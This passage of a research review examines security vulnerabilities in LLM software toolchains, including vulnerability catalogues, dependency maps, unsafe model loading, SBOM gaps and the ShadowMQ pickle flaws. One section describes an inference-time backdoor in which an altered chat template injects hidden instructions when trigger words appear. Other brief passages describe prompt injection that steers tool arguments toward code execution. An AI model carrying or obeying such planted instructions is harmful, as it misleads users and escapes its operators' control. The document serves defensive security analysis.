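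The larger counts have problems too. The researchers tuned their search terms against TensorFlow's advisories, so the search probably worked best on TensorFlow. They also defined vulnerabilities broadly enough to include a division by zero during training, fixed in Keras, that many developers would call an ordinary bug. With those caveats, Caffe, which is tiny, had the most vulnerabilities per line of code and PyTorch had the fewest.

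The study's discussion of why flaws are hard to detect is more useful for the 2024 claim. In one example, PyTorch tried to use every GPU in a machine and could run out of memory if some were weaker than others, and the error message misled developers about where to look. In another, OpenCV's developers had to patch a problem twice because their first workaround for a feature missing from an Intel plugin slowed the program and could produce wrong results. Both problems arose from how the software interacted with something outside it, as one would expect from the agenda. These cases illustrate the difficulty, but the study does not measure it, because it did not compare them with similar work on simpler systems.

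### The works cited for the 2024 claim

In the 2024 agenda, Wang and colleagues attach three references to their sentence about systematic vulnerability analysis:

- *Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is about agents, programs in which a model acts by calling other software.
- *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) is about remote code execution in applications that contain a model. One route is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads.
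- *A New Era in LLM Security* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is about security concerns in real-world systems built on LLMs.

All three deal mainly with what people build around a finished model. The agenda cites Liu and colleagues elsewhere for risks in "downstream applications". It cites other sources, including reports on MLflow and NLTK, for flaws in the development toolchain.

The three works therefore give the claim only indirect support. They are evidence that systems containing models have security problems, some of which may also affect data loaders or training frameworks. But the claim is about a trend, so to test it, researchers would have to compare toolchains of different sizes, or follow one as it grew, and record how much effort vulnerability analysis took.

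### A catalogue of 529 vulnerabilities

Three of the agenda's four authors later helped build a catalogue, which they posted in 2025 and have since revised. Wang and colleagues first searched GitHub for projects with terms such as "LLM", "GPT", "agent" and "RAG". They kept active projects with more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and more than 30 issues, then removed tutorials and other unsuitable entries by hand, which left 567 projects.

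They then collected 4,157 raw records. The largest sources were the public CVE list run by MITRE, with 1,729 records, and huntr, a bug-bounty site that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI software, with 1,497. GitHub's advisory database supplied 342 records, and four security companies supplied 589.

The researchers discarded records from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, along with records about unrelated software and duplicates across sources. This left 597, and after a close reading they removed another 68 that were off topic or lacked detail. The final catalogue covers 77 projects and contains 529 vulnerabilities, about an eighth of the raw records. The published account of the filtering contains an error, because the removals listed for GitHub would leave no records, yet 92 went on to the next step. The researchers have released the data, so others can check the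 final list.

Two authors labelled each vulnerability by its cause, its effect and the part of the toolchain it affected. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. They scored 0.65 after independently labelling a random tenth of the records, then 0.91 on another tenth after a training session on the guidelines. Agreement stayed above 0.8 for the full set, and a third author settled disputes. The labels are therefore consistent, though the definitions behind them may still be debatable.

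| Component | Layer | Average per project | Vulnerabilities | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and operations tools | Model | 11.3 | 124 | 11 |
| Retrieval (RAG) frameworks | Data | 10.5 | 21 | 2 |
| Applications and front ends | Application | 10 | 210 | 21 |
| Gateways | Application | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Training frameworks | Model | 7.4 | 67 | 9 |
| Inference | Model | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Quantization | Model | 7 | 7 | 1 |
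| Agent frameworks | Application | 3.4 | 41 | 12 |
| Vector databases | Data | 2.7 | 8 | 3 |
| Serving | Model | 2.3 | 21 | 9 |
| Data pipelines | Data | 2.3 | 9 | 4 |
| Plugins and tool calling | Application | 1.3 | 4 | 3 |

Retrieval frameworks find documents for a model to use in its answers. They often use a vector database, which stores text as lists of numbers so that programs can search for similar passages. Operations tools, or LLMOps, monitor and manage models in use.

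By the authors' count, the application layer has 50.3% of the vulnerabilities, the model layer 42.7% and the data layer 7.2%. The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because the stated total for the application layer, 266, is one more than the sum of its components. The model and application layers have almost the same average per project, at 7.3 and 7.2 vulnerabilities.

Much of the catalogue lies outside the path from raw data to a running service. Data pipelines, training frameworks, quantization, inference, serving and gateways together have 121 vulnerabilities, or 23% of the total, and including operations tools raises this to 245, or 46%. Most of the rest are in chat interfaces and other applications that use a model someone else trained. Statistics for the whole catalogue therefore describe web applications at least as much as the development toolchain.

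### Ordinary flaws and LLM-specific ones

Wang and colleagues classify 431 of the vulnerabilities, or 81.5%, as traditional, meaning they could occur in any software. Path traversal is the largest group, with 121. Another 91 are injection flaws, in which a program treats text from outside as code, a command or part of a web page. A further 76 are access control failures, and 43 let an outsider make a program contact an address or open a file of their choice. The remaining 100 include memory errors, divisions by zero and requests that use up a server's resources.

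The other 98, or 18.5%, are what the authors call LLM-specific. They fall into four groups:

- Handling of LLM resources (54): the program reads a model, template, dataset or similar file unsafely. Unsafe deserialization of models accounts for 28 of these, and template injection, as in LiteLLM, for 7.
- Unchecked model output (24): the program trusts what the model writes. For example, LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, ran Python code that a model had generated (CVE-2023-39662). An attacker who could influence the prompt could therefore run code on the server.
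- Weaknesses in operations tools (16): in a tool called Lunary, a user from one organisation could create, edit or delete prompts in datasets belonging to another.
- Distributed training (4): machines in a cluster trust each other's messages too much.

The line between the two classes is debatable. Loading a malicious pickle file is dangerous in any Python program, but the catalogue counts it as LLM-specific when the file holds a model. It attributes the flaws in operations tools to traditional attack methods, but includes them because they affect LLM workflows. It sorts these vulnerabilities partly by what they put at risk and partly by how they work.

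A stricter rule would count a flaw as LLM-specific only if it depended on model-generated text. Only the 24 cases of unchecked output clearly meet that test, which would put the share at 4.5%. A looser rule might count every flaw in LLM software. The figure of 18.5% is a reasonable middle choice, but it depends on how "LLM-specific" is defined.

### Why some categories are nearly empty

The catalogue contains only nine vulnerabilities of any cause in data pipelines, and only four that result specifically from distributed training. Training frameworks have 67 vulnerabilities in total, but most of these have causes that can also occur on a single machine, such as memory corruption.

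These areas might really be safer, since data pipelines and training clusters often run on private networks, whereas a chat interface has to accept input from strangers. But isolation mainly affects who can exploit a flaw. It doesn't make the code correct, and a malicious file can still get in through a download, as it could with NLTK.

There is stronger evidence that researchers have examined them less. After filtering, 348 of the 529 records, or 66%, came from the bug bounty platform huntr. Bounty hunters have good reason to choose programs they can install quickly and flaws they can demonstrate with little effort. A missing access check in a web interface is much easier to demonstrate than a fault that appears only when hundreds of machines exchange data. The research gap that the 2024 agenda described for distributed training also suggests that these components have received less scrutiny.

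The search method may have added to the imbalance. A general-purpose data library may not mention LLMs, GPT or agents on its GitHub page, so a search for those terms can miss it even if LLM developers use it to prepare training data. A tool's maintainers may also never issue a CVE for behaviour they consider intended, such as PyTorch's unprotected traffic between training machines.

The same uncertainty affects whole projects. Of the 567 projects that Wang and colleagues selected, 490 have no vulnerability in the catalogue. Some of these may be well written and others may never have had a serious audit, but the two groups look identical in the data.

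The number of recorded flaws equals the number that exist multiplied by the share that people find and publish, so a small count reveals little on its own. In the data from Lai and colleagues, the NVD's count for TensorFlow was about 19% of the vulnerabilities they identified, while its count for PyTorch was less than 0.5%. If data pipelines had TensorFlow's rate, nine records would imply about 48 flaws. At PyTorch's rate, they would imply nearly 2,000. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because the rates come from other software and a broader definition, but the range is too wide to conclude that data pipelines are safe.

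The four distributed-training cases also suggest that a category with few vulnerabilities can still contain severe ones. In version 2.9.1 of Ray, a framework for spreading work across machines, the client and server exchanged pickle data. An attacker could run code on the server without logging in by sending it a malicious message. The compromised server could then send malicious data to every connected client, including developers' own computers, so one entry in the catalogue can mean that a whole cluster is exposed.

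### What GitHub's advisories add

For a second catalogue, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "vllm". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 software packages.

The advisories have no field that records whether an LLM is involved, so the researchers checked each package by hand. They judged 84 packages, with 226 advisories, to be LLM software. Another 16, with 34 advisories, were general tools that often appear in LLM systems, such as the workflow program n8n. The other 33 had little to do with LLMs, although their 35 advisories had matched the search. An automatic search would have included these false matches, which makes the toolchain harder to monitor.

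The most common weakness was code injection, which appeared 24 times. Command injection and unsafe deserialization each appeared 22 times, and path traversal 18 times. Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of new weakness classes specific to LLM systems and concluded that LLM software mostly inherits familiar problems.

The apparent conflict with the 98 LLM-specific vulnerabilities in the earlier catalogue is mostly a difference in labels. Wang and colleagues would call the unsafe loading of a model file LLM-specific, while Shifat and colleagues would record it as CWE-502 (unsafe deserialization), and both descriptions are accurate.

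The absence of new classes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted labels from the existing CWE list. Such a count can't easily reveal a kind of flaw that has no label yet. Lai and colleagues, who assigned categories by hand, found no good CWE match for nearly 9% of their vulnerabilities.

Path traversal accounts for 23% of the vulnerabilities in the 529-entry catalogue, but its main category, CWE-22, appears in at most 6% of the GitHub advisories. The two catalogues cover different periods, and their software differs because the later search included terms for newer tools that connect models to other programs. The earlier catalogue's heavy use of huntr may also have contributed to the gap, because path traversal is usually easy to demonstrate. The ranking of weaknesses depends a good deal on where researchers get their records.

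Shifat and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 advisories from the two relevant groups of packages. They labelled each with one or more of the ten LLM risks published by OWASP, a foundation that works on software security. "Supply chain" applied to 44 advisories, "excessive agency" (giving a model too much power to act) to 20, and prompt injection to 18. More than one risk applied to 37 of the advisories.

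Some of the combinations describe a path through several parts of a system. In one advisory, an attacker's prompt could influence the arguments that a model passed to a tool. The system sent those arguments, without checking them properly, to an interface that could execute them. The CWE label on such an advisory describes the faulty line of code but not how an attacker reaches it. The authors conclude that the main risks in their sample came from interactions between components more often than from inside the model.

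That conclusion supports the 2024 claim, though less strongly than it appears from the figures. "Supply chain" is a very broad category, so it is likely to apply to many flaws in shared packages. Some of the categories also overlap by definition, so two labels don't always mean two separate failures. Of the 12 advisories labelled "improper output handling", 10 were also labelled "prompt injection", because planting instructions in a prompt is an obvious way to control a model's output. Many of the examples involve agents and tools, and it is unclear how far the pattern extends to data preparation or training.

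### Is neglected basic practice a better explanation?

If about four in five flaws are ordinary, the main problem may be that developers neglect basic security. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent path traversal, check permissions and keep untrusted input out of commands. On this view, the toolchain needs more careful programming and routine scanning, and a new theory of how complex systems fail would add little.

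The distribution of flaws supports this view. Operations tools, retrieval frameworks and applications have the highest averages in the catalogue, at about 10 or 11 vulnerabilities per project. These are often web programs that developers wrote quickly and later exposed to the internet. Wang and colleagues warn that many frameworks deployed this way were meant for local experiments and lack adequate access control. Serving software, which is technically demanding, averages only 2.3. If technical complexity were the main cause of recorded flaws, the order would probably be different.

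*Summoning Demons* and the audit by Xiao and colleagues both used an ordinary fuzzer and found ordinary bugs in widely used libraries. Although Xiao and colleagues had trouble fuzzing the models themselves, they expected conventional analysis methods to work on deep-learning frameworks in general.

A common type of flaw can still be hard to find. The vLLM vulnerability CVE-2025-47277 would appear in a catalogue as unsafe deserialization, one of the most familiar weaknesses, but a reviewer had to understand PyTorch's networking to find it. The category describes the mistake in the code, not how much of the surrounding system someone had to understand to notice it.

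Selection also affects which flaws are recorded. If researchers mostly use methods designed for single programs, they will mostly find flaws that are visible in single programs. A fault that arises between two projects is harder to find and report, because each maintainer can reasonably say that their own code works as intended. Ordinary flaws could therefore make up a large share of published records even if many complex ones remained undiscovered. However, this argument can't show that the hidden flaws exist, so it is reasonable to ask for examples.

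Counting every flaw equally may hide differences in severity. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also finds that most vulnerabilities in LLM software are conventional, but 51.2% of those with a model in the loop were critical, the highest severity band. The share was much lower for other flaws in LLM software and for flaws in conventional software. A small group of unusual flaws could therefore cause much of the harm, although these cases concern applications more than training or data preparation.

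The sceptical explanation is convincing for applications and operations tools, which have hundreds of records, most of them describing basic mistakes. It is much weaker for data pipelines and distributed training, which have too few records to support any explanation.

Researchers could test the two explanations by checking, for each of the 529 vulnerabilities, whether a competent reviewer with a standard scanner would have found it by looking at one project alone. If the answer were nearly always yes, neglected practice would explain most of the catalogue. If finding many of the flaws required knowledge of another project or a particular configuration, complexity would explain more of it. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Shifat and colleagues classified their records this way, and the standard CWE labels are no substitute.

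## What maps of packages and model files show

Catalogues record where researchers have found flaws, but not which systems contain the flawed component. In dependency studies, researchers start with a project, list what it relies on, and look up each item in databases of known vulnerabilities.

### How researchers match packages to flaws

Most dependency studies follow roughly these steps:

1. The researchers read a project's manifest, a file such as *requirements.txt* in which developers name the packages the project needs. If there is no manifest, they can search the code for import statements, but these give no version numbers.
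2. Each package has dependencies of its own. The researchers follow these until they reach packages that need nothing further.
3. They work out the versions. A manifest may name an exact version or accept a range, in which case the installed version can depend on the date of installation.
4. They compare the names and versions with a vulnerability database such as OSV.

A match shows that a project has, or could install, a version with a known flaw, but not that the project ever runs the flawed code. Suppose an image library has a flaw in the part that reads one rare file format. A program that uses the library only to resize its own logo contains the flaw but never reaches it. Even if a program reaches the flawed code, an attacker usually needs some control over the input to exploit it.

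Researchers can check whether code is reachable by building a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues did this in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) for Python code that developers publish alongside their models. They started with 128,487 files, and 67,009 (52%) remained after they traced the calls that could happen while a model loads. The method can miss reachable code, because a Python program can decide while running which module to import.

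### Known flaws in LLM repositories

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined the GitHub code of 52 open-source language models. They identified 482 packages from the code's import statements, including 94 that come with Python itself. They then collected all 890 vulnerabilities that the security company Snyk had recorded for these packages. This total can include flaws in versions that none of the 52 projects ever installed.

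The most common weakness, with 262 of the vulnerabilities (29%), was denial of service, in which an attacker makes a program crash or stop responding. Only 29 vulnerabilities involved arbitrary code execution. Three packages accounted for 71% of the total: TensorFlow, Django (a web framework) and Ansible (a server configuration tool). The figures therefore describe a few large, well-documented projects more than the typical LLM dependency.

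The researchers also checked the versions named in manifests. Of 33 repositories with a manifest (30 elsewhere in the paper), 25 listed at least one version with a known vulnerability or a range that included such a version. Counting ranges this way probably overstates the problem, because an installer normally chooses the newest version allowed, which may already contain the fix.

Long manifests also make at least one match likely. The average manifest had about 12 entries, and 23.2% of all entries matched a known vulnerability. If matches were independent and every manifest had 12 entries, about 96% of repositories would have at least one match. The actual share was lower, at 76%, perhaps because matches cluster in certain packages. In the Transformers library, 18 of the 22 version entries matched.

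Half of the vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues studied were publicly disclosed more than 56.2 months, or nearly five years, after the release of the first affected version. In an earlier study of Python packages in general, Alfadel, Costa and Shihab found that the figure was 39 months. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLM dependencies may receive less scrutiny than mature Python packages.

A longer search time would be fairly direct evidence for the 2024 claim, but the comparison has several weaknesses. TensorFlow and Django dominate the sample, and both are well known, so lack of scrutiny is a doubtful explanation. Developers had released fixes for 68.9% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure, which suggests that someone often knew about the flaw earlier. One TensorFlow release fixed 117 low-severity flaws, and a batch that large can shift the median.

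The studies also cover different periods. A flaw that takes ten years to find can appear only in data collected at least ten years after it was introduced, so a later study will tend to include longer delays. A fairer test would compare LLM packages with other Python packages over the same years and give each package equal weight.

### Depth and concentration

Two other studies mapped much larger networks. Hu, Nie and colleagues collected LLM-related packages from PyPI and npm, the main public package collections for Python and JavaScript (*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, 2025). Ma, Quan and colleagues started with 3,859 applications on Hugging Face and traced the libraries they depend on (*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, 2025).

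| | Hu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Packages or libraries | 13,486 | 8,862 |
| Typical depth of dependencies | 1.59 on average | 7 (the most common depth) |
| Maximum depth | 9 | 15 |
| Known vulnerabilities | 180 | 1,229 |

The maps differ mainly because the researchers used different rules for which dependencies to include. Hu and colleagues added a dependency only if they considered it relevant to LLMs, so many of their chains end where general-purpose software begins. Ma and colleagues followed every library until it had no further dependencies. In their map, the image library pillow had the most critical vulnerabilities, 36, but an analyst who examined only LLM software might never look at it.

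Ma and colleagues found that 49% of the applications in their sample relied on a library with a known vulnerability. Fixed versions existed for 1,152 of the 1,229 vulnerabilities, so most could be fixed by installing updates. The 49% figure isn't specific to language models, because the sample includes many image and speech applications. FLUX.1-dev, the model used by the most applications, generates images.

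Both maps are highly concentrated. In the study by Hu and colleagues, five packages accounted for 37.3% of all downstream chains. OpenAI's client library alone had 1,891 direct dependents. This concentration counts somewhat against the 2024 claim, because a thorough audit of a few packages could benefit much of the network.

Concentration also makes averages misleading. Hu and colleagues found that a vulnerable package affected an average of 142 packages two steps away, but the median was only 5. One flaw in Transformers, CVE-2023-6730, could affect 1,336 downstream packages. The researchers acknowledge that a flaw causes harm only if downstream software calls the vulnerable code, so 1,336 is closer to an upper limit than a count of vulnerable programs.

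The number of important packages may be manageable, but their versions can be combined in too many ways to manage. The map has 13,486 packages and 28,704 dependencies if each package appears once, and about 213,000 entries and 820,000 dependencies if every version is listed separately. Hu and colleagues also found 35,667 "diamonds", in which a package depends on another through two different routes. If the routes have different version requirements, the installer has to find a version that satisfies both, and a security update to one package may be impossible until another changes.

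### Models as dependencies

A model is also a dependency, though a package manifest rarely lists it. Application code usually specifies the model, and a library downloads it when the program runs. Ma and colleagues identified these links from information that developers had entered on Hugging Face. Only 2,008 of the 3,859 applications listed their models.

From those applications, the researchers identified 2,975 models and followed records of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in both directions. The resulting map covers 109,211 models, 90.1% of which came from 161 originals. One chain was 40 generations deep. The concentration is real, but the map probably exaggerates it because the search started with models that people already used and then collected their descendants.

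Records for datasets were much worse. Of 2,406 datasets, only 68 had a recorded link to another dataset. Ma and colleagues attribute the low number mainly to poor documentation, though datasets may also be less connected than models. The catalogues also have few records on data preparation, so two different methods leave the same part of the toolchain largely unexamined.

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what developers do with risky models. They started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged, for instance because loading the file could run code. They found 3,757 of these models named in public GitHub code, across 5,040 repositories. The most frequently named was a tiny model that Hugging Face made for its own automated tests, so a mention doesn't always mean a product uses the model.

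One widely used example is the text classifier distilbert-student. Its name appears in 449 repositories and 82 applications hosted on Hugging Face. Other developers have fine-tuned it into 24 models, only four of which had switched to Safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced each flagged model's name in the code with a marker and traced where the marker went. Sometimes a program passed the name directly to a loading function. In other cases the name first went through variables or helper functions, so a simple text search near the loading function would miss it. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's origin or a comparison with a trusted fingerprint.

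They then checked whether the code loaded each model in a way that could trigger its particular flaw. The check covered 289 models and 554 relevant loading paths, which are routes from a model's name to a function that can load it. All but one of the paths met the conditions for the flaw. Of those 553 paths, 533 involved unsafe deserialization and 20 involved code that could run as part of the model itself.

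This analysis goes much further than matching names, but it doesn't show that 99.8% of uses are exploitable. The researchers restricted it to suitable loading functions in the most common frameworks. They also counted some paths as unsafe because the code didn't explicitly turn on a protection. Newer versions of PyTorch load only weights by default, so the same line of code may be unsafe with an old version and protected with a new one. Nguyen and colleagues caution that not every instance is exploitable. A firmer answer would require knowing the installed versions and, ideally, running a test in an isolated environment.

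### Code that comes with a model

Some models need their own Python code as well as weights, usually because the Transformers library doesn't support their design. A user allows this code to run by turning on a setting called *trust_remote_code*. The code then has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. Storing the weights as safetensors offers no protection here, because the danger is in the accompanying code.

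Siddiq and colleagues searched for custom code on five model-hosting sites. On Hugging Face, they found it in 36,697 of about 2.1 million repositories, or 1.7%. The share was somewhat higher on OpenCSG and ModelScope. All 42 repositories on the two smallest sites, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, contained custom code.

The researchers ran three static analysers on the files that could execute during loading. The table gives the share of custom-code repositories on the three larger sites that each analyser flagged.

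| Site | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% |

Which site looks least safe depends on the analyser. Bandit flags OpenCSG most often, Semgrep flags ModelScope most often, and CodeQL flags Hugging Face most often, though by a narrow margin. Someone who used only one analyser could confidently name a least safe site that the results from the other two would contradict.

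The analysers disagree because they look for different things. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were "assert" statements, which are checks that Python can skip in some settings and are usually low risk. Semgrep mostly reported unsafe deserialization. One rule produced 98% of CodeQL's findings, and it looks for comparisons of secret values whose duration could help an attacker guess the secret.

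The CodeQL result deserves some suspicion because a rule that relies on variable names could confuse two meanings of "token". In security software, a token is often a secret key, but in language-model code it is usually a piece of text. Siddiq and colleagues don't establish that this confusion occurred, but they note that static analysers produce false alarms and that many of the timing findings may not be exploitable. Their results show where to look for flaws but don't provide a reliable count.

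### How a template changes a model's answers

A sandbox can stop a chat template from running code on the server, as the LiteLLM flaw allowed. But a template can cause harm without breaking the template engine's rules, by adding instructions that the user never wrote.

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered GGUF files, which hold both a model's weights and its chat template. They changed only the template, so that it added a hidden instruction when a request contained certain words. Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15% when those words appeared. Otherwise the models behaved almost normally, so a routine quality test would probably have missed the change.

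The team repeated the test with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. On average, the success rates on the other three engines differed from llama.cpp's by less than 5%. This makes sense because all four engines process the template before the request reaches the model. An audit of any one engine's source code would not have found the problem, since the engine was working as its developers intended.

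The altered files also passed Hugging Face's automated security scans. Reviewing templates may still be easier than reviewing models. As of April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on the site but only 3,130 distinct templates. A reviewer could check each distinct template once, or an operator could compare a downloaded template with the original developer's version. Neither check requires analyzing the weights.

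### What SBOMs record

The 2024 agenda proposed SBOMs to track these dependencies. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which replaces US guidance from 2021. The older guidance asked for basic facts such as each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the new version keeps the same core principles and explicitly covers AI software and online services.

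The G7 countries have also issued separate guidance for AI. An Italian legal site attributes it to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group under the title *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026), and SecurityWeek gives the English title as *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The guidance treats AI systems as software that still needs an ordinary SBOM, plus information about the AI components.

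SPDX, a widely used SBOM standard, has had profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0 (April 2024). According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the AI profile covers a model's version, licence, architecture, training data and known limitations. Such a record, often called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), could help an operator find every application built on a particular model, which a list of Python packages can't do.

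The standard provides places for this information, but someone still has to supply it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes a generator from OWASP that collects public information from a model's Hugging Face page, including its description, licence and configuration. If the developer never named the training data, the generator can find little information about it. The researchers also checked that each file had the expected structure, but a file can pass that check and contain incomplete or false information.

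### How accurate the generators are

Ordinary SBOM generators make mistakes even with Python packages. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) compares their output with dependency lists from each language's own tools. For Python, GitHub's generator listed more components than Microsoft's, but Microsoft's found a larger share of the real components and included fewer wrong ones.

Wrong version numbers are a particular problem because an operator needs the version to match a component to a known flaw. In a Python test described in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), the generator gh-sbom got the version right 66.6% of the time. This figure may overstate its accuracy, since a blank counted as correct if the reference data also had no version. Generators could also fail for simple reasons, such as a developer listing dependencies in *install.txt* instead of *requirements.txt*.

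The literature review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) cites research showing that attackers could manipulate an SBOM, a list of a system's software components, by exploiting differences in how the tools that generate it read package files. An operator might then search the SBOM for a vulnerable package, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

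Researchers don't fully agree on how to measure the accuracy of SBOM generators, partly because they lack a shared understanding of what a component is, as *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) discusses. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) uses lock files as its reference. Some package managers use these files to record the exact version of everything they install. Lock files are a sensible reference for installed packages, but a generator could get a perfect score and still miss anything the package manager didn't install.

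Several parts of an LLM system can fall into this gap:

| What an SBOM may miss | Example | Why a package list may not show it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied code | Code that one inference engine takes from another | Copying code doesn't add a package |
| Bundled binaries | A compiled library inside a Python package | The list may name the package but not its contents |
| GPU drivers | The driver that the supercomputing centre upgraded during the Apertus project | Administrators install it separately |
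| Templates | The chat template inside a GGUF file | It arrives with the model |
| Runtime flags | Sentence splitting in Megatron-LM | The operator chooses the setting when starting the job |

These gaps follow from how package-based generators work, and the accuracy tests don't measure how often the gaps cause harm. Some can be partly closed. A scan of the finished container can find system software that the Python manifest leaves out, and an operator can record the driver version and a fingerprint of each template. Saving the launch settings would show which optional features a job had turned on.

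## What comparing code across projects shows

Copied code, which package lists miss, can carry a flaw from one project to another, and two teams can also make the same mistake independently. Researchers look for these vulnerability variants by taking a known flaw and searching other code for the same mechanism. If variants are easy to recognise, one discovery can help secure many projects, and a large toolchain becomes more manageable. The discovery helps much less if each variant looks different or needs its own repair.

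### How one mistake appeared in six projects

An inference engine often consists of several processes, sometimes on different machines, that send each other messages. Many engines use the ZeroMQ messaging library for this. Its Python version has a function, *recv_pyobj()*, that receives a message and passes it straight to pickle. If the program doesn't check who sent the message, anyone who can reach the connection can run code on the receiving machine.

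In 2024, Oligo Security found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October, and the flaw received the identifier CVE-2024-50050. Oligo then looked at other inference software and found nearly identical code in five more projects: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. It published the cases together in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

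Copying explains some of the spread. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server borrowed logic from both projects. Oligo gives no comparable evidence for the others. Oligo found Meta's flaw first, and The Hacker News described it as the root cause, but that doesn't mean vLLM or NVIDIA copied it. Some teams may have chosen the same convenient function on their own, and Oligo says the documentation rarely mentions its risks. A search for copied code could find the SGLang and Max Server cases but miss any that arose independently.

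Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack and advertises it at the end of its report. The vendors' fixes and CVE records are good evidence that the flaws were real, but Oligo's claims about how widely the flaws reached are less well supported. For example, Oligo lists well-known companies that use SGLang but doesn't say whether any of them used the vulnerable feature or exposed it to a network. It also doesn't report how many projects it checked and found safe, so readers can't estimate from the six cases how common the flaws are.

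### Different repairs for the same flaw

| Project | CVE | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON | Fixed in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default | Advisory lists 0.10.0 as the patched version |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on each message's sender | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack | Fixed in June 2025 |
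| SGLang | None in Oligo's report | Made incomplete fixes | Partly fixed in November 2025; more flaws followed in 2026 |
| Sarathi-Serve | None in Oligo's report | No patch | Unpatched in November 2025 |

Meta and Modular removed the dangerous step by switching to JSON and MessagePack, a more compact format, which normally carry only data. NVIDIA's check uses an HMAC, a code that a sender can compute only with a secret key. The check should stop senders who don't have the key, but an attacker who takes over a machine that holds it could still send messages that pass.

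vLLM's status is less clear. Oligo counts the flaw as fixed because vLLM switched to a newer engine, V1, by default. But MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) records that the maintainers decided not to fix the old V0 engine, because it was already off by default and the repair would have been invasive. They advised anyone who still needed it to use a secure network. Later, vLLM (2025) listed version 0.10.0 as patched in its own advisory. An operator who turned V0 back on in an earlier version could therefore still have had the flaw, even though a summary of the case might describe it as fixed.

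The vLLM flaw was also less useful to attackers than the shared name ShadowMQ might suggest. It affected only installations that split a model across several machines. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the vulnerable code connects to the main vLLM machine, so an attacker would mainly use the flaw to spread to the other machines after taking over the main one. An attacker who could redirect network traffic might also exploit it. Almost the same line of code can therefore pose different risks in two projects, depending on where it sits in each system.

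In 2026, Orca Security, another security vendor, reported three more flaws in SGLang, all involving pickle. Two of them, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, let an outsider run code if the operator had exposed certain features to the network. The third, CVE-2026-3989, was in a script that replays saved requests. According to CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosures, version 0.5.10 addressed all three.

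Researchers at Antiproof independently found CVE-2026-3059 and reported it to the maintainers, along with three other flaws, on 10 March, the day before Orca published. When CERT/CC published a note about the other three on 15 May, the maintainers had not responded and there was no official patch. Oligo didn't specify which of SGLang's earlier fixes were incomplete, so it is unclear whether any of the 2026 flaws were left over from ShadowMQ.

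### The pattern in newer features

The same mechanism has turned up in several other places:

- OSV's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) describes it in vLLM's support for Mooncake, which shares KV-cache data between machines. vLLM fixed this case in version 0.8.0.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) records it in the inference engine LightLLM, which received pickle data over WebSocket, a web protocol, instead of ZeroMQ.
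- In April 2026, CipherWatch's *KTransformers AI Inference Framework Exposes Unauthenticated RCE via Pickle Deserialization* (2026) reported it in the part of KTransformers that schedules work. The program accepted connections on every network interface.
- VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes it in LMDeploy from version 0.9.2 until 0.16.0. The engine did check that each message had the expected type, but only after pickle had already decoded it.

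Many of these flaws are in features that divide the work of serving a model. In disaggregated serving, for example, one group of machines processes the prompts and another generates the answers, so they have to exchange KV-cache data. Work that once stayed inside one program now crosses a network, and developers have to decide which other processes each one should trust. An operator can therefore have more connections to secure without installing more projects. This is some of the best evidence for the 2024 claim, although nobody has measured how much extra work the connections create for analysts.

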